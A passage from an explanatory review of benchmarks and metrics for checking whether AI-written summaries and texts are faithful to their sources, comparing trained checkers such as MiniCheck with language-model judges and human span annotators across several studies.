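One summary sentence in *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the source, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labour. A checker has to notice that the sentence makes several claims, and then combine remarks from different parts of the source to test them. Labelled examples of such errors are scarce, so the paper has language models produce them:

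1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For "Ana is older than Ben", they might be "Ana was born in 1980" and "Ben was born in 1985".
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences and therefore supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again without one of the sentences. If a further check confirms that a fact has lost its support, the new document and the claim become an unsupported example.

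The paper also starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarizes part of a document in one sentence, and the procedure then deletes source sentences one at a time to see which deletions leave the summary unsupported.

These methods produced 14,000 examples. The best version of MiniCheck, which has 770 million parameters, adds 21,000 difficult NLI examples, for a total of 35,000. That is less than 1% of the number used to train AlignScore.

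The paper tests MiniCheck on LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten human-labelled datasets of summaries, answers to questions and other claims. Most of the claims come from recent language models. The costs below are for checking all 13,000 test examples.

| Checker | Average balanced accuracy (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | $107 |
| MiniCheck | 74.7 | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1 | $165 |
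| AlignScore | 70.4 | $0.20 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9 | $0.85 |
| SummaC-Conv | 62.1 | $0.85 |

MiniCheck comes within a point of GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the price, although that price excludes the cost of using GPT-4 to write its training data. SummaC-Conv beat the other version of SummaC on older benchmarks but trails it here. This may be because all the trained checkers were tested with a fixed cut-off instead of one tuned to each dataset.

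Splitting sentences into single facts before checking them made little difference to accuracy. It raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points while doubling the cost, and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4 points.

### The leaderboard and newer models

The benchmark's website, LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, has since added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth. A larger trained checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, ranks first there, and Bespoke Labs, which developed it, reports its score as 77.4% in *Bespoke MiniCheck*. But the competing models that the website describes as new date from 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, so the ranking is little evidence of how trained checkers compare with current judges.

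Results from January 2026 suggest that the best model judges now outperform trained metrics. The results cover interviews (Wizwand's *Binary Fact-checking on MediaSum*) and council meetings (Wizwand's *Binary Fact-checking on MeetingBank*), both of which LLM-AggreFact also uses. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

| Checker | Type | MediaSum | MeetingBank |
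|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Model judge | 85.4 | 84.0 |
| o3 | Model judge | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 | Model judge | 80.2 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Model judge | 75.9 | 86.3 |
| InFi-Checker (Qwen) | Trained | 80.4 | 78.5 |
| AlignScore | Trained | 75.8 | 76.5 |
| MiniCheck | Trained | 74.3 | 77.8 |

GPT-5 scores 6 points higher than MiniCheck on interviews and 10 points higher on meetings. However, the ranking of the judges differs between the two. GPT-5 comes first on meetings, but on interviews two older models score higher and another trained checker matches it.

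### FaithBench: summaries that detectors disagree about

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted the annotators for *FaithBench* to focus on difficult cases. They started with a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, where many language models summarize the same short passages. Some passages are easy to get wrong. For example, one says that "Hourglass" is a song by the duo Disclosure and also an album by James Taylor, and GPT-4o's summary puts the song on Taylor's album.

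Five detectors then judged summaries by ten language models. Three of the detectors were trained models, including Vectara's own HHEM, and the other two were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 acting as judges. Bao and colleagues kept passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. After they removed confusing passages, 66 passages and their 660 summaries remained.

Annotators marked the unsupported words in each summary and gave them one of three labels:

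| Source | Summary | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A train was 2 hours 45 minutes late | It was almost 3 hours late | Questionable |
| President Biden visited Japan | Joe Biden was in Japan | Benign |
| Penguins cannot fly | No birds can fly | Unwanted |

"Questionable" means that people may disagree about whether there is an error. "Benign" means that the source doesn't contain the information but readers would accept it, usually because it is common knowledge. Benign additions are unfaithful under the usual definition, but FaithBench counts them as consistent when it scores detectors. A detector therefore loses points for correctly flagging that "Joe" is missing from the source, so the score depends on real-world knowledge as well as on whether the source supports the summary.

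The benign and unwanted labels are also rather hard to tell apart, as annotators gave different labels to two inferences that most readers would make. One summary calls *Finding Dory* a film when the passage mentions only its directors and screenplay, and the annotators labelled this benign. Another describes 77,984 confirmed cases across China in February 2020 as cases of "the disease", and they labelled this unwanted because the passage doesn't mention a disease.

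Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.75 for summaries labelled either consistent or unwanted. It fell to 0.58 when questionable summaries formed a third group and benign ones counted as consistent. Both figures come from a second round, after the annotators had discussed their differences. In the first round, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

No detector did well. GPT-4-Turbo had the highest balanced accuracy, at 57.7%, followed by GPT-4o at 56.3%. The best version of MiniCheck reached 55.0%, and GPT-3.5 was below chance at 44.9%.

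### How the selection lowers the scores

Choosing summaries on which the detectors disagree automatically lowers their scores. When two detectors give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on those summaries is 50%, however good they are.

With five detectors the effect is less absolute but still large. Suppose each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. If a benchmark keeps only the summaries that split them three to two, the majority will be right four times as often as the minority. The average accuracy on these summaries is then

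$$\frac{4}{5}\times\frac{3}{5} + \frac{1}{5}\times\frac{2}{5} = 56\%$$

Detectors with 80% accuracy would therefore score barely better than guessing. This is only an illustration, because FaithBench did not require such an even split, but it shows that a detector can score near 50% on FaithBench and still be much more accurate on ordinary summaries.

The selection doesn't fully explain the low scores. A detector that wasn't used to choose the summaries would still score 80% if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the detectors that were. GPT-4-Turbo and MiniCheck weren't used, yet both scored below 60%. Either the chosen summaries are hard, or detectors tend to make the same mistakes.

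Automatic rankings of the summarizers matched human judgments better than verdicts on individual summaries did, at least at first. HHEM's three versions scored between 49% and 56% on FaithBench's individual summaries. Vectara's leaderboard, which relies on HHEM and also covers easier summaries, ordered only 6 of the 45 pairs of summarizers differently from a human ranking that counted all three labels. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) later reported 16 such reversals, but FaithBench had grown to 75 passages by then, so the two counts are not strictly comparable.

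### Whole summaries or single claims

Tamber and colleagues ran trained detectors and model judges on four datasets. The summaries in one of them, AggreFact, come from fine-tuned models like BART and T5, and the rest come from large language models. The table gives each method's balanced accuracy, in percent, when it judges a whole summary at once. GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, use a prompt from FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark.

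| Method | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval (meetings) | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 |
| MiniCheck (355M) | 74.2 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 55.0 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7B) | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 82.6 | 76.3 | 65.9 |
| o3-mini | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 |

AlignScore is 9 points behind GPT-4o on the older summaries and 30 points behind on RAGTruth. The larger trained checker performs about as well as GPT-4o on every dataset except FaithBench.

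Much of the gap on FaithBench disappears when the detectors check one claim at a time. AlignScore rises from 50.3% to 62.8%, and HHEM rises from 52.6% to 66.7%, 2 points below the best judge. Splitting did not help MiniCheck in another test, but that test split single sentences rather than whole summaries. However, the splitting on FaithBench was done by Llama-3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, and needing such a large model removes most of a small detector's cost advantage.

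### FaithJudge: showing the judge annotated examples

Tamber and colleagues also propose FaithJudge, which includes in the judge's prompt other summaries of the same article and the errors that annotators marked in them. For each FaithBench summary, the prompt contains the other nine summaries of its article. This raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy from 68.8% to 84.0%. A majority vote of several models did no better than o3-mini alone.

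These figures are not comparable with those in the FaithBench paper, because Tamber and colleagues left out summaries labelled questionable or benign. With nearly the same prompt, GPT-4o scored 56.3% in the original test and 62.5% in theirs. One version of MiniCheck scored 55.0% in both, so unclear labels can't be the main reason for its poor result.

Benign additions remain a problem for FaithJudge, which accepted 50 of the 84 summaries in that category. Counting the category as unfaithful would lower its balanced accuracy from 84.0% to 80.4%.

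FaithJudge suits a leaderboard, where new models summarize the same articles, but it can't check a summary of an article that nobody has annotated. The annotations may also reveal some of the answers, because if several models make the same mistake, the judge only has to recognize an error it has already been shown. With more examples, FaithJudge caught more errors but raised slightly more false alarms.

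### Shallow features

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, ask if metrics test whether the source supports a summary or only respond to surface features. They trained a small neural network to predict human labels from six such features, none of which requires understanding the text. The features include how many word pairs and names a summary shares with its source, how many of its words are new, and how much shorter it is.

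They then used this network to sort other summaries by difficulty. A summary was easy if the network labelled it correctly with reasonable confidence, and hard if the network was wrong but not especially unsure. They tested six metrics on each group: QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a GPT-4o-mini judge. All six did best on the easy summaries, and the two oldest, QuestEval and SummaC-Conv, did much worse on the hard ones.

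This fits the objection that metrics reward copying, but the test also has a selection effect. The hard summaries are by definition those whose surface features are misleading. Copied text is usually more faithful, so even a sensible metric would probably perform worse on the exceptions. Summaries with wrong human labels would also tend to end up in the hard group.

### Corrections and harmless edits

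Ramprasad and Wallace ran a more direct test using pairs of summaries, one unfaithful and the other corrected by a person with as few changes as possible. They compared the effect of these corrections with the effect of edits that should not matter, such as paraphrasing, using synonyms or reordering sentences. A language model made the second set of edits, which may occasionally have introduced errors.

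QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve after corrections, and SummaC-Conv's did not rise. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores when a rewrite used "not" to express the same meaning. Only the GPT-4o-mini judge's scores consistently responded to corrections and were largely unaffected by the other edits.

One edit added an irrelevant sentence from the source and left the original error in place. This raised most metrics' scores at least as much as a real correction did. For metrics that average over sentences, the formula guarantees such a gain. In the earlier SummaC example, adding a copied sentence with a score of 0.99 would raise the summary's average from 0.67 to 0.75, although the third sentence would be no better supported.

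### Inflating the scores with filler

Ramprasad and Wallace also searched high-scoring summaries for common phrases and found "the document discusses". They tested this phrase, and a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document, both alone and at the end of summaries. Alone, these additions scored more than 0.2 points above real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Added to a summary, they raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting an error and often more than the difference between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller ones. They hardly affected the GPT-4o-mini judge's scores.

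Some of the paper's examples show where the increase comes from:

| Metric | Summary alone | Filler alone | Average of the two | Summary with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

For MiniCheck and UniEval, the inflated score is the average of the two parts' scores. Using the lowest sentence score, as the strict rule requires, would remove the gain from the filler. AlignScore and SummaC-Conv rise by more than averaging can explain, so the filler must also affect them in some other way. But Ramprasad and Wallace chose these examples to be striking, and four cases are too few to show how common either pattern is.

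### When the source contradicts what the judge knows

Facts that model judges learned in training can affect their ratings even when the source contradicts those facts. Small metrics are less likely to have this weakness. Ramprasad and Wallace gave the GPT-4o-mini judge Wikipedia articles altered to support a false claim, so it should have rated the false claim as consistent and the true one as unsupported. It scored the true claim higher in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered articles, it scored the false claim higher in only 0.2% of cases.

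The judge was still right about 97% of the time when the article contradicted well-known facts. But this comparison is easy, because one claim has full support and the other has none. The judge's scores for the two claims were also closer together when the article was false, which could matter more where the difference in support is small.

### Self-preference and several judges

A judge may also give higher scores to texts that it wrote or that resemble its own writing. Liu and colleagues used G-Eval, with GPT-4 as the judge, to score news summaries by GPT-3.5 and by freelance writers. GPT-4 gave the GPT-3.5 summaries higher average scores even on articles where people preferred the writer's summary. However, the human raters agreed little more than chance would predict (alpha = 0.07), and they judged overall quality instead of faithfulness.

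*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averaged the results of three judges to counter self-preference. Its 1,719 requests each included a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each decided whether a response was fully supported, under the strict rule. A model's score was the average share of its responses that the three judges accepted.

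Jacovi and colleagues report that judges rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models, though real differences in quality could explain part of this. The published scores allow a fairer comparison of the three models that were both judges and contestants. On average, these models gave their own responses 82.9% and received 80.9% from the other two judges. Each judge and each contestant has equal weight in both averages, so differences in strictness or quality cancel out. The remaining self-preference is about 2 points, some of which could be chance.

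Averaging the scores of three judges still leaves a third of the advantage a model gets from judging its own responses, and a model that isn't a judge gets no such advantage. Judges vary more in strictness than in self-preference. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 91.4% on the public requests, while GPT-4o gave it 82.0%.

Self-preference may also depend on the judging method. When Tamber and colleagues tried three judges with FaithJudge, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked o3-mini's responses slightly above its own, while o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick both ranked Gemini's first.

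A response can be faithful to its source because it says almost nothing. One answer to a request for the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy just calls it clean and renewable with "some challenges too". The three judges in FACTS Grounding therefore also check whether a response addresses the request, and it counts as inaccurate if all three agree that it doesn't. This check lowered scores by 1 to 5% and swapped the ranks of the top two models.

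### Choosing the judges' prompts

Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts for each judge on 402 responses with human labels, and the results depended heavily on the prompt. With one prompt, GPT-4o accepted 98% of the unsupported responses and still had a raw accuracy of 83.7%, because most responses were supported. With the prompt they chose, which asked for a label for every sentence, GPT-4o's raw accuracy fell to 80.5%, but it accepted only 32% of the unsupported responses.

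Prompts were chosen by macro-F1, but for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, choosing by balanced accuracy would have given a different prompt. The selected prompt missed 45% of the unsupported responses and wrongly rejected 11% of the supported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 72%. Another prompt missed only 21% and wrongly rejected 22%, for a balanced accuracy of 78%. Its macro-F1 was slightly lower because supported responses were much more common.

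### GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 as judges

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) updated the benchmark, replacing the three judges with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It compared the old and new judges on 320 responses with human labels. The published figures imply that 68 of these responses were unsupported, which is enough to calculate how many each judge caught. In the table, the old judges use the old prompt and the new judges use a slightly revised one.

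| Judge | Raw accuracy (%) | Supported responses accepted (%) | Unsupported responses caught (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.9 | 83.3 | 48.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 75.9 | 88.5 | 29.4 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.9 | 98.8 | 14.7 | 56.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.8 | 78.6 | 27.9 | 53.3 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro has the highest raw accuracy but flagged only 10 of the 68 unsupported responses. GPT-5 flagged 46, but it also flagged more than a quarter of the supported ones. The old judges did considerably better on the earlier set of 402 responses, so the newer set seems to be harder. Stronger models released since GPT-5 may well do better.

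GPT-5 looks much less accurate here than on summaries of interviews and meetings, probably partly because of the length of the responses. Under the strict rule, one wrongly flagged sentence is enough for the whole response to be marked unfaithful. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of supported sentences and its errors are independent, it will accept a completely faithful 20-sentence response only 67% of the time ($0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$).

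## Texts written from live data: people and models mark the same errors

Span annotation shows which sentence in a 20-sentence response is wrong, while a yes-or-no verdict on the whole response doesn't. Several groups have compared people and language models as span annotators on *live data*, meaning recent records from public websites, such as weather forecasts and match results. A model can't have learned a description of last week's match in training, and there is no reference text to compare its output with.

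Strong models agree with people on errors in texts written from live data about as well as people agree with each other, but people don't agree with each other very much. When researchers checked the marks by hand, about half of the people's marks and about half of the models' marks were wrong.

### Marking basketball reports by hand

*A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) describes a careful version of the procedure for computer-written basketball reports. Three people read each report and mark every wrong number, name or other word. They also mark statements they can't check and *context errors*, which are true statements that mislead in context. For example, one report says that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points". Thomas did score 15 points, but he played for the other team.

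If a mistake can be corrected in several ways, annotators must choose the correction that needs the fewest marks. The researchers then combine the three sets of marks by majority vote. As in the researchers' later work, annotators judge whether a statement is true in the real world rather than whether the data supports it.

Finding good annotators was hard. Of the 18 crowd workers who tried the qualifying test, 10 made no effort and 4 found less than 70% of the known errors. Three of the 4 who passed marked all 21 reports. Marking each report took about 25 minutes per person and cost about $30 in total.

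The three workers found 418 errors, or about 20 per report. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.79 for the type of error. That is high, but Thomson and Reiter calculated it after evening out small differences in the length of the marks and correcting marks that broke their instructions. Even then, all three workers agreed on only 237 of the 418 errors. In 117 cases, one worker had marked nothing, usually because they had missed the error. All three agreed on 71% of the wrong names but only 36% of the wrong words, such as "strong" to describe a team's poor first half.

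*Generation Challenges* (Thomson and Reiter, 2021) describes a competition between faster methods, with an answer key made by the same procedure. Three workers marked 90 reports, and 30 of these served as the test. The best automatic entry turned the game data into simple sentences, selected those most similar to each sentence of the report, and used a trained language model to mark the errors. The best entry overall used rules and small trained models to highlight likely errors for one human annotator to check. The table gives the percentage of errors that each found in the 30 test reports.

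| Method | Names | Numbers | Other words | Context errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best automatic entry | 75 | 78 | 51 | 0 | 69 |
| Automatic highlighting and one person | 92 | 86 | 68 | 75 | 84 |

None of the automatic entries found any context errors. The best one processed each sentence separately, so it could not detect that the previous sentence was about the other team. Comparisons were also difficult. Every automatic entry missed the error in a description of the Nets "out-scoring" the Kings 28–28. All of these entries predate current language models, which can process a whole report and its data at once.

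### Contradictory, not checkable, misleading

Four years later, Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, applied span annotation to texts by language models. These are the same two researchers who proposed the NLI score. Their tool, Quintd, collects new records from public websites. They simplified the error types to four:

- *Contradictory* (or "incorrect"): the text conflicts with the data.
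- *Not checkable*: the data neither confirm nor rule out the statement.
- *Misleading*: the statement gives a false impression in its context.
- *Other*: for example, bad grammar or repetition.

Contradictory statements are intrinsic errors, and statements that are not checkable are extrinsic errors. In the basketball reports, by contrast, "not checkable" also included statements that would take too long to check. Misleading statements don't fit neatly into either type. For example, the data support the statement that Isaiah Thomas scored 15 points, but not the suggestion that he scored them for the Grizzlies.

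In Kasner and Dušek's study, human annotators and GPT-4 each found at least one error in more than 80% of the texts by three open models, Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr. They agreed on how bad the models were, but they could have reached the same percentage by marking entirely different words.

Checking such texts is slow. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) reports that the average weather record in Quintd's first collection is about 3,300 tokens long. Song and colleagues considered the task too complex for crowd workers, so they had three researchers mark the errors. They also measured how much of the data each text covered, since a system can make fewer errors by including less of the data.

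### Comparing two sets of marks

Ordinary agreement statistics need a fixed list of items to label. Span annotators decide where each item begins and ends as well as its label, so *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds a version of Krippendorff's alpha for marks of any length.

A simpler method is to count characters. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of characters that two annotators marked, then

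$$\text{F1} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

If one annotator marks "Boston Celtics" (14 characters) and another marks "the Boston Celtics" (18), they share 14 characters, so F1 is 28/32, or 0.88. But if one marks Lou Williams's name and the other marks the numbers wrongly credited to him, F1 is 0, although both noticed the same mistake. *Soft* F1 counts all shared characters, whatever type of error each annotator chose, while *hard* F1 counts them only if the types match.

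Another measure, gamma (γ), is more forgiving. It pairs up the two annotators' marks so that the total mismatch in position and type, $\delta_o$, is as small as possible. It then compares this with the mismatch expected by chance, $\delta_e$:

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\delta_o}{\delta_e}$$

This has the same form as Krippendorff's alpha, but two marks can earn partial credit for being close together.

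People agree less about spans than about whole texts, whichever measure is used. For *RAGTruth* (2024), two paid annotators with relevant degrees checked responses from language models. They agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but 78.8% of spans. In translation, where span annotation is well established, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports an F1 of at most 0.51 between two rounds of human marking.

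Marking errors is harder for models in one way, because they produce new text and have no built-in way to point at words they have read. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, compare three solutions: copying out the whole text with tags around the errors, giving the position of each error as a number, and quoting the words that are wrong. Tagging was the most reliable. Quoting was competitive and used fewer tokens, but a quotation doesn't always match the text exactly. Some of the disagreement between models and people may therefore come from the output format, even where both spotted the same problem.

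### Language models as span annotators

*Large Language Models as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) reports the main comparison. Its data-to-text part uses 1,200 texts that language models wrote about weather forecasts, phones and football matches. Crowd workers who had passed a screening test marked the errors, and several language models did the same.

F1 was low throughout, but the strongest models agreed with the workers about as well as the workers agreed with each other. Marking a thousand texts cost about $500 with people and as little as $3.60 with a model. Thomson and Reiter's procedure, at $30 a text, would cost about $30,000 for the same number.

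Kasner and colleagues then checked whether a sample of the marks pointed to real errors. In the data-to-text task, 49 of 108 human marks were correct (45%), compared with 52 of 108 model marks (48%). The three-mark difference is negligible, so people and models were about equally unreliable. Across two of the study's three tasks, 49.5% of the model marks were correct.

Models may not perform as well as people on other tasks. In the translation study, human annotators agreed with each other more than with any of the four models on most types of error. The exception was deciding that a passage contained no error, where Qwen3.5-397B agreed with the human annotators more than they agreed with each other.

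### When half the marks are wrong

Two annotators can have a low F1 with each other even if both find many of the real errors. Suppose that a set of texts contains 100 real errors of equal length, and that two annotators each make 100 marks, half of them correct. If each finds a random half of the real errors, they will have about 25 in common. Their F1 then depends on how many of their false alarms also coincide.

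| | All false alarms differ | Half the false alarms coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors that both mark | 25 | 25 |
| False alarms that both mark | 0 | 25 |
| F1 between the annotators | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| F1 of each annotator against the real errors | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shared marks that are correct | 100% | 50% |

The annotators are equally accurate in both columns, but their agreement is twice as high in the second because they make the same mistakes. Keeping only the shared marks would give a short but fully correct list of errors in the first column, and a list that is half wrong in the second.

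Matching human agreement is a modest achievement when the humans are right less than half the time. A model that does so can replace a screened crowd worker, which is useful at $3.60 per thousand texts, but not necessarily an expert who checks each figure against the data. Checking only the marks that people and models share would show which column is closer to the truth.

The hand check also doesn't detect errors that annotators missed, because it covers only the marks they made. An annotator who marked one obvious error in each text and ignored the rest would have received a perfect score.

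If the false alarms are equally common in every system's texts, the number of marks can still show which system is worse. False alarms matter much more under the strict rule, because a text with a single mark is about as likely to be faithful as unfaithful, even if the annotator missed nothing.

Majority voting removes many false alarms but discards the number of annotators who objected. In *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition on detecting unsupported output, the annotators were split on 29% to 32% of the items. As an alternative, the organisers treated the share of annotators who objected as a probability, and a study of hotel descriptions does something similar.

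### Hotel highlights

Hotel highlights are single sentences that advertise one feature of a hotel. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) studied highlights that a language model had written from hotel descriptions, in a project with the travel company trivago. Thirty people labelled each of 120 highlights as having no error, an unsupported statement, a contradiction, or both kinds of error. Removing people who missed an obvious planted error left 19 to 22 labels for each highlight. Promotional phrases such as "a local gem" did not count as errors.

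They then measured how well various automatic scores matched the share of people who had found an error.

| Measure | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Entailment, newer model (ModernBERT) | 0.67 |
| Single-word overlap | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 |
| BLEU | 0.51 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.41 |
| Similarity of sentence embeddings (LaBSE) | 0.12 |
| Entailment, older model (DeBERTa) | 0.08 |

Counting shared words did almost as well as the best trained model. With only 120 highlights, a measured correlation of 0.63 is consistent with a true value of about 0.5 to 0.7, so the top two measures are effectively tied. The older entailment model scored nearly every highlight close to 0 or 1, so its scores could not show degrees of support.

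Two differences help explain why this result is so unlike the one for news summaries, where ROUGE-1 had a correlation of only 0.11 on SummEval. There the metric compared each summary with a human-written reference, while here it compares each highlight with its source, much as PARENT's word lookup does. The labels here are also better, because averaging about 20 people's judgements removes most of the noise in individual ones, and any reasonable metric correlates better with a less noisy target.

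The texts themselves probably also help people and models agree. A highlight is short and tends to reuse the description's wording, so the words of an invented fact stand out. One description covers a hotel in Dubai near the Mall of the Emirates. A faithful highlight invites guests to shop there, and 7 of its 13 words appear in the part of the description that the paper prints. An unfaithful one mentions views across the Hudson River to New Jersey, and only 3 of its 16 words ("the", "and" and "from") appear in that part.

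Word overlap would fail if the errors reused words from the source. The same description puts the hotel 7.0 km from Dubai Marina and 12.1 km from Dubai Mall, so "The hotel is 7.0 km from Dubai Mall" is false, even though every word of it is in the description. Contradictions like this seem to be rare in highlights. In a larger set, annotators marked contradictions in 7% of the highlights and statements they couldn't check in 20%.

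But invented names can't be the whole explanation. Names like the Hudson River are nouns, yet overlap of nouns alone reached only 0.41, compared with 0.55 for adjectives. Schmidtová and colleagues don't explain this difference. They recommend reporting word overlap when nothing better is available. That seems fair for texts this short, but a system that learned to copy the description would get a perfect score.

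### Poor marks from people, too many or too few from models

For the larger set, Schmidtová and colleagues had 124 crowd workers mark the errors in 496 highlights, with two workers per highlight. They ran three pilot studies, offered a bonus for careful work and spent almost £800. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks. Experts on hotel data then examined 60 of the marks and found no error in 32 of them, so 47% of the marks were correct. This is very close to Kasner and colleagues' figures for people and models.

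False alarms were more common with long descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the text marked it as an error, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. Two workers could easily miss the same fact, and apparently sometimes did, since soft F1 between the two groups of workers was 0.34 for long descriptions and 0.28 for short ones. Agreement was higher where the marks were less accurate, as in the second column of the example with 100 errors.

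The three language models behaved very differently from each other:

- GPT-4o marked far too much and often gave nonsensical reasons. On the short descriptions it made 298 marks, compared with 144 and 161 by the two groups of workers.
- OpenAI's o3-mini marked very little, but its few marks were accurate.
- Google's Gemma 3 came closest to the workers' mix of error types, but it rarely used "not checkable".

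Asking the models to be more lenient, with an example of a correct highlight, made them mark more errors.

Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that no model agreed with the workers as well as the workers agreed with each other. Their figures for short descriptions don't quite support this. GPT-4o's soft F1 with one group of workers was 0.289, compared with 0.284 between the groups, and its hard F1 with the other group was 0.147, compared with 0.106 between the groups. These higher scores aren't evidence that GPT-4o marked errors well. It marked about twice as much as the workers, so more of its marks were bound to overlap with theirs.

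F1 against these workers' marks is a poor test of a judge, because half of the marks were false alarms and a judge that marked only the real errors would lose score for leaving them out. Both o3-mini and Gemma 3 passed an attention check that most of the workers failed. Labels for news summaries also have problems, as the conflicts between FRANK and the XSum study show, but crowd workers' marks seem especially unreliable when the source is long. Recruiting only native English speakers with approval ratings above 90% didn't prevent this.

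The experts also estimated how much each of the 60 marked errors might harm the business. Thirty-two were false alarms. Of the other 28, 13 were too minor for guests to complain about, 13 might lead to complaints, and 2 might lead to demands for compensation or damage the company's reputation. The strict rule would count all 28 as equally serious.

### TAPEX on new tables

*FreshTab* (Onderková, Plátek and colleagues, 2025) collected Wikipedia tables from February to May 2025, after the tested models' training data ended. Language models wrote one-sentence observations about these tables and older ones from an existing benchmark. Crowd workers marked the errors using Kasner and Dušek's four types.

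Two models trained for table entailment, TAPAS and TAPEX, then scored the same sentences. Llama 3.3 70B also scored them, using a prompt close to the workers' instructions. The Llama judge's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.53 with the human results, compared with 0.12 for TAPAS and 0.11 for TAPEX. TAPEX did better on simple statements than on those requiring more complex logic.

TAPEX would also have led to the wrong conclusion about new data. It scored all four of the human-checked models lower on new tables from a balanced mix of topics than on the old tables, but the workers found fewer factual errors in all four models' sentences about the new tables, 390 in total compared with 461. Onderková and colleagues think that the models wrote safer, simpler sentences about unfamiliar tables, such as which qualifying group France was in. TAPEX also counts an empty output as unsupported,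 which lowers the scores of models that sometimes produce no answer, while TAPAS counts it as correct.

The choice of judge mattered here too. On the old tables, Gemma 3's judgements had a correlation of 0.82 with the workers' for its own sentences, but between 0.43 and 0.61 for those of other models. Onderková and colleagues preferred the Llama judge because its results were more even. They describe the difference in Gemma 3's results as self-bias, which usually means that a judge is too generous to its own output, but the high correlation means that Gemma 3 judged its own sentences unusually well.

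### Clinical trials

The older kind of entailment model did badly on medical summaries as well. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise the records of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. One annotator rated 51 summaries from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness, including correct numbers, omitted results and unsupported claims. A small DeBERTa model estimated how strongly the trial record implied each sentence of a summary, and the summary's score was the average of those estimates.

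This score had a Spearman correlation of 0.304 with the annotator's overall ratings. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.53, so the true correlation could be negligible or fairly good. The score was also the best of three entailment scores that Williams tried, so the p-value of 0.03 overstates the evidence.

The score did worst on unsupported claims. These were the summaries' most serious weakness, with an average rating of only 1.55 out of 3, but the score's correlation with these ratings was −0.06. Williams's explanation is that a plausible claim can get a high entailment score if nothing in the record contradicts it. That would be a fault of this model, because a competent NLI model should label such a claim neutral and give it a low probability of entailment.

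A more likely cause is that the model gave almost everything a low score. The three systems averaged only 0.16 to 0.25, so supported sentences must often have scored as low as invented ones. The correlation of 0.08 on hotel highlights came from a larger version of the same DeBERTa model, while the newer model reached 0.67 on that task. Williams's result is therefore weak evidence against entailment metrics in general.

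But it does cast doubt on the paper's main finding. Adding related medical articles to the prompts raised the average entailment score by 0.0125, a statistically significant increase across 1,800 pairs of summaries. Such a small increase, in a score that can't detect the most common error, doesn't show that the summaries became more faithful.

### Data that a model may not believe

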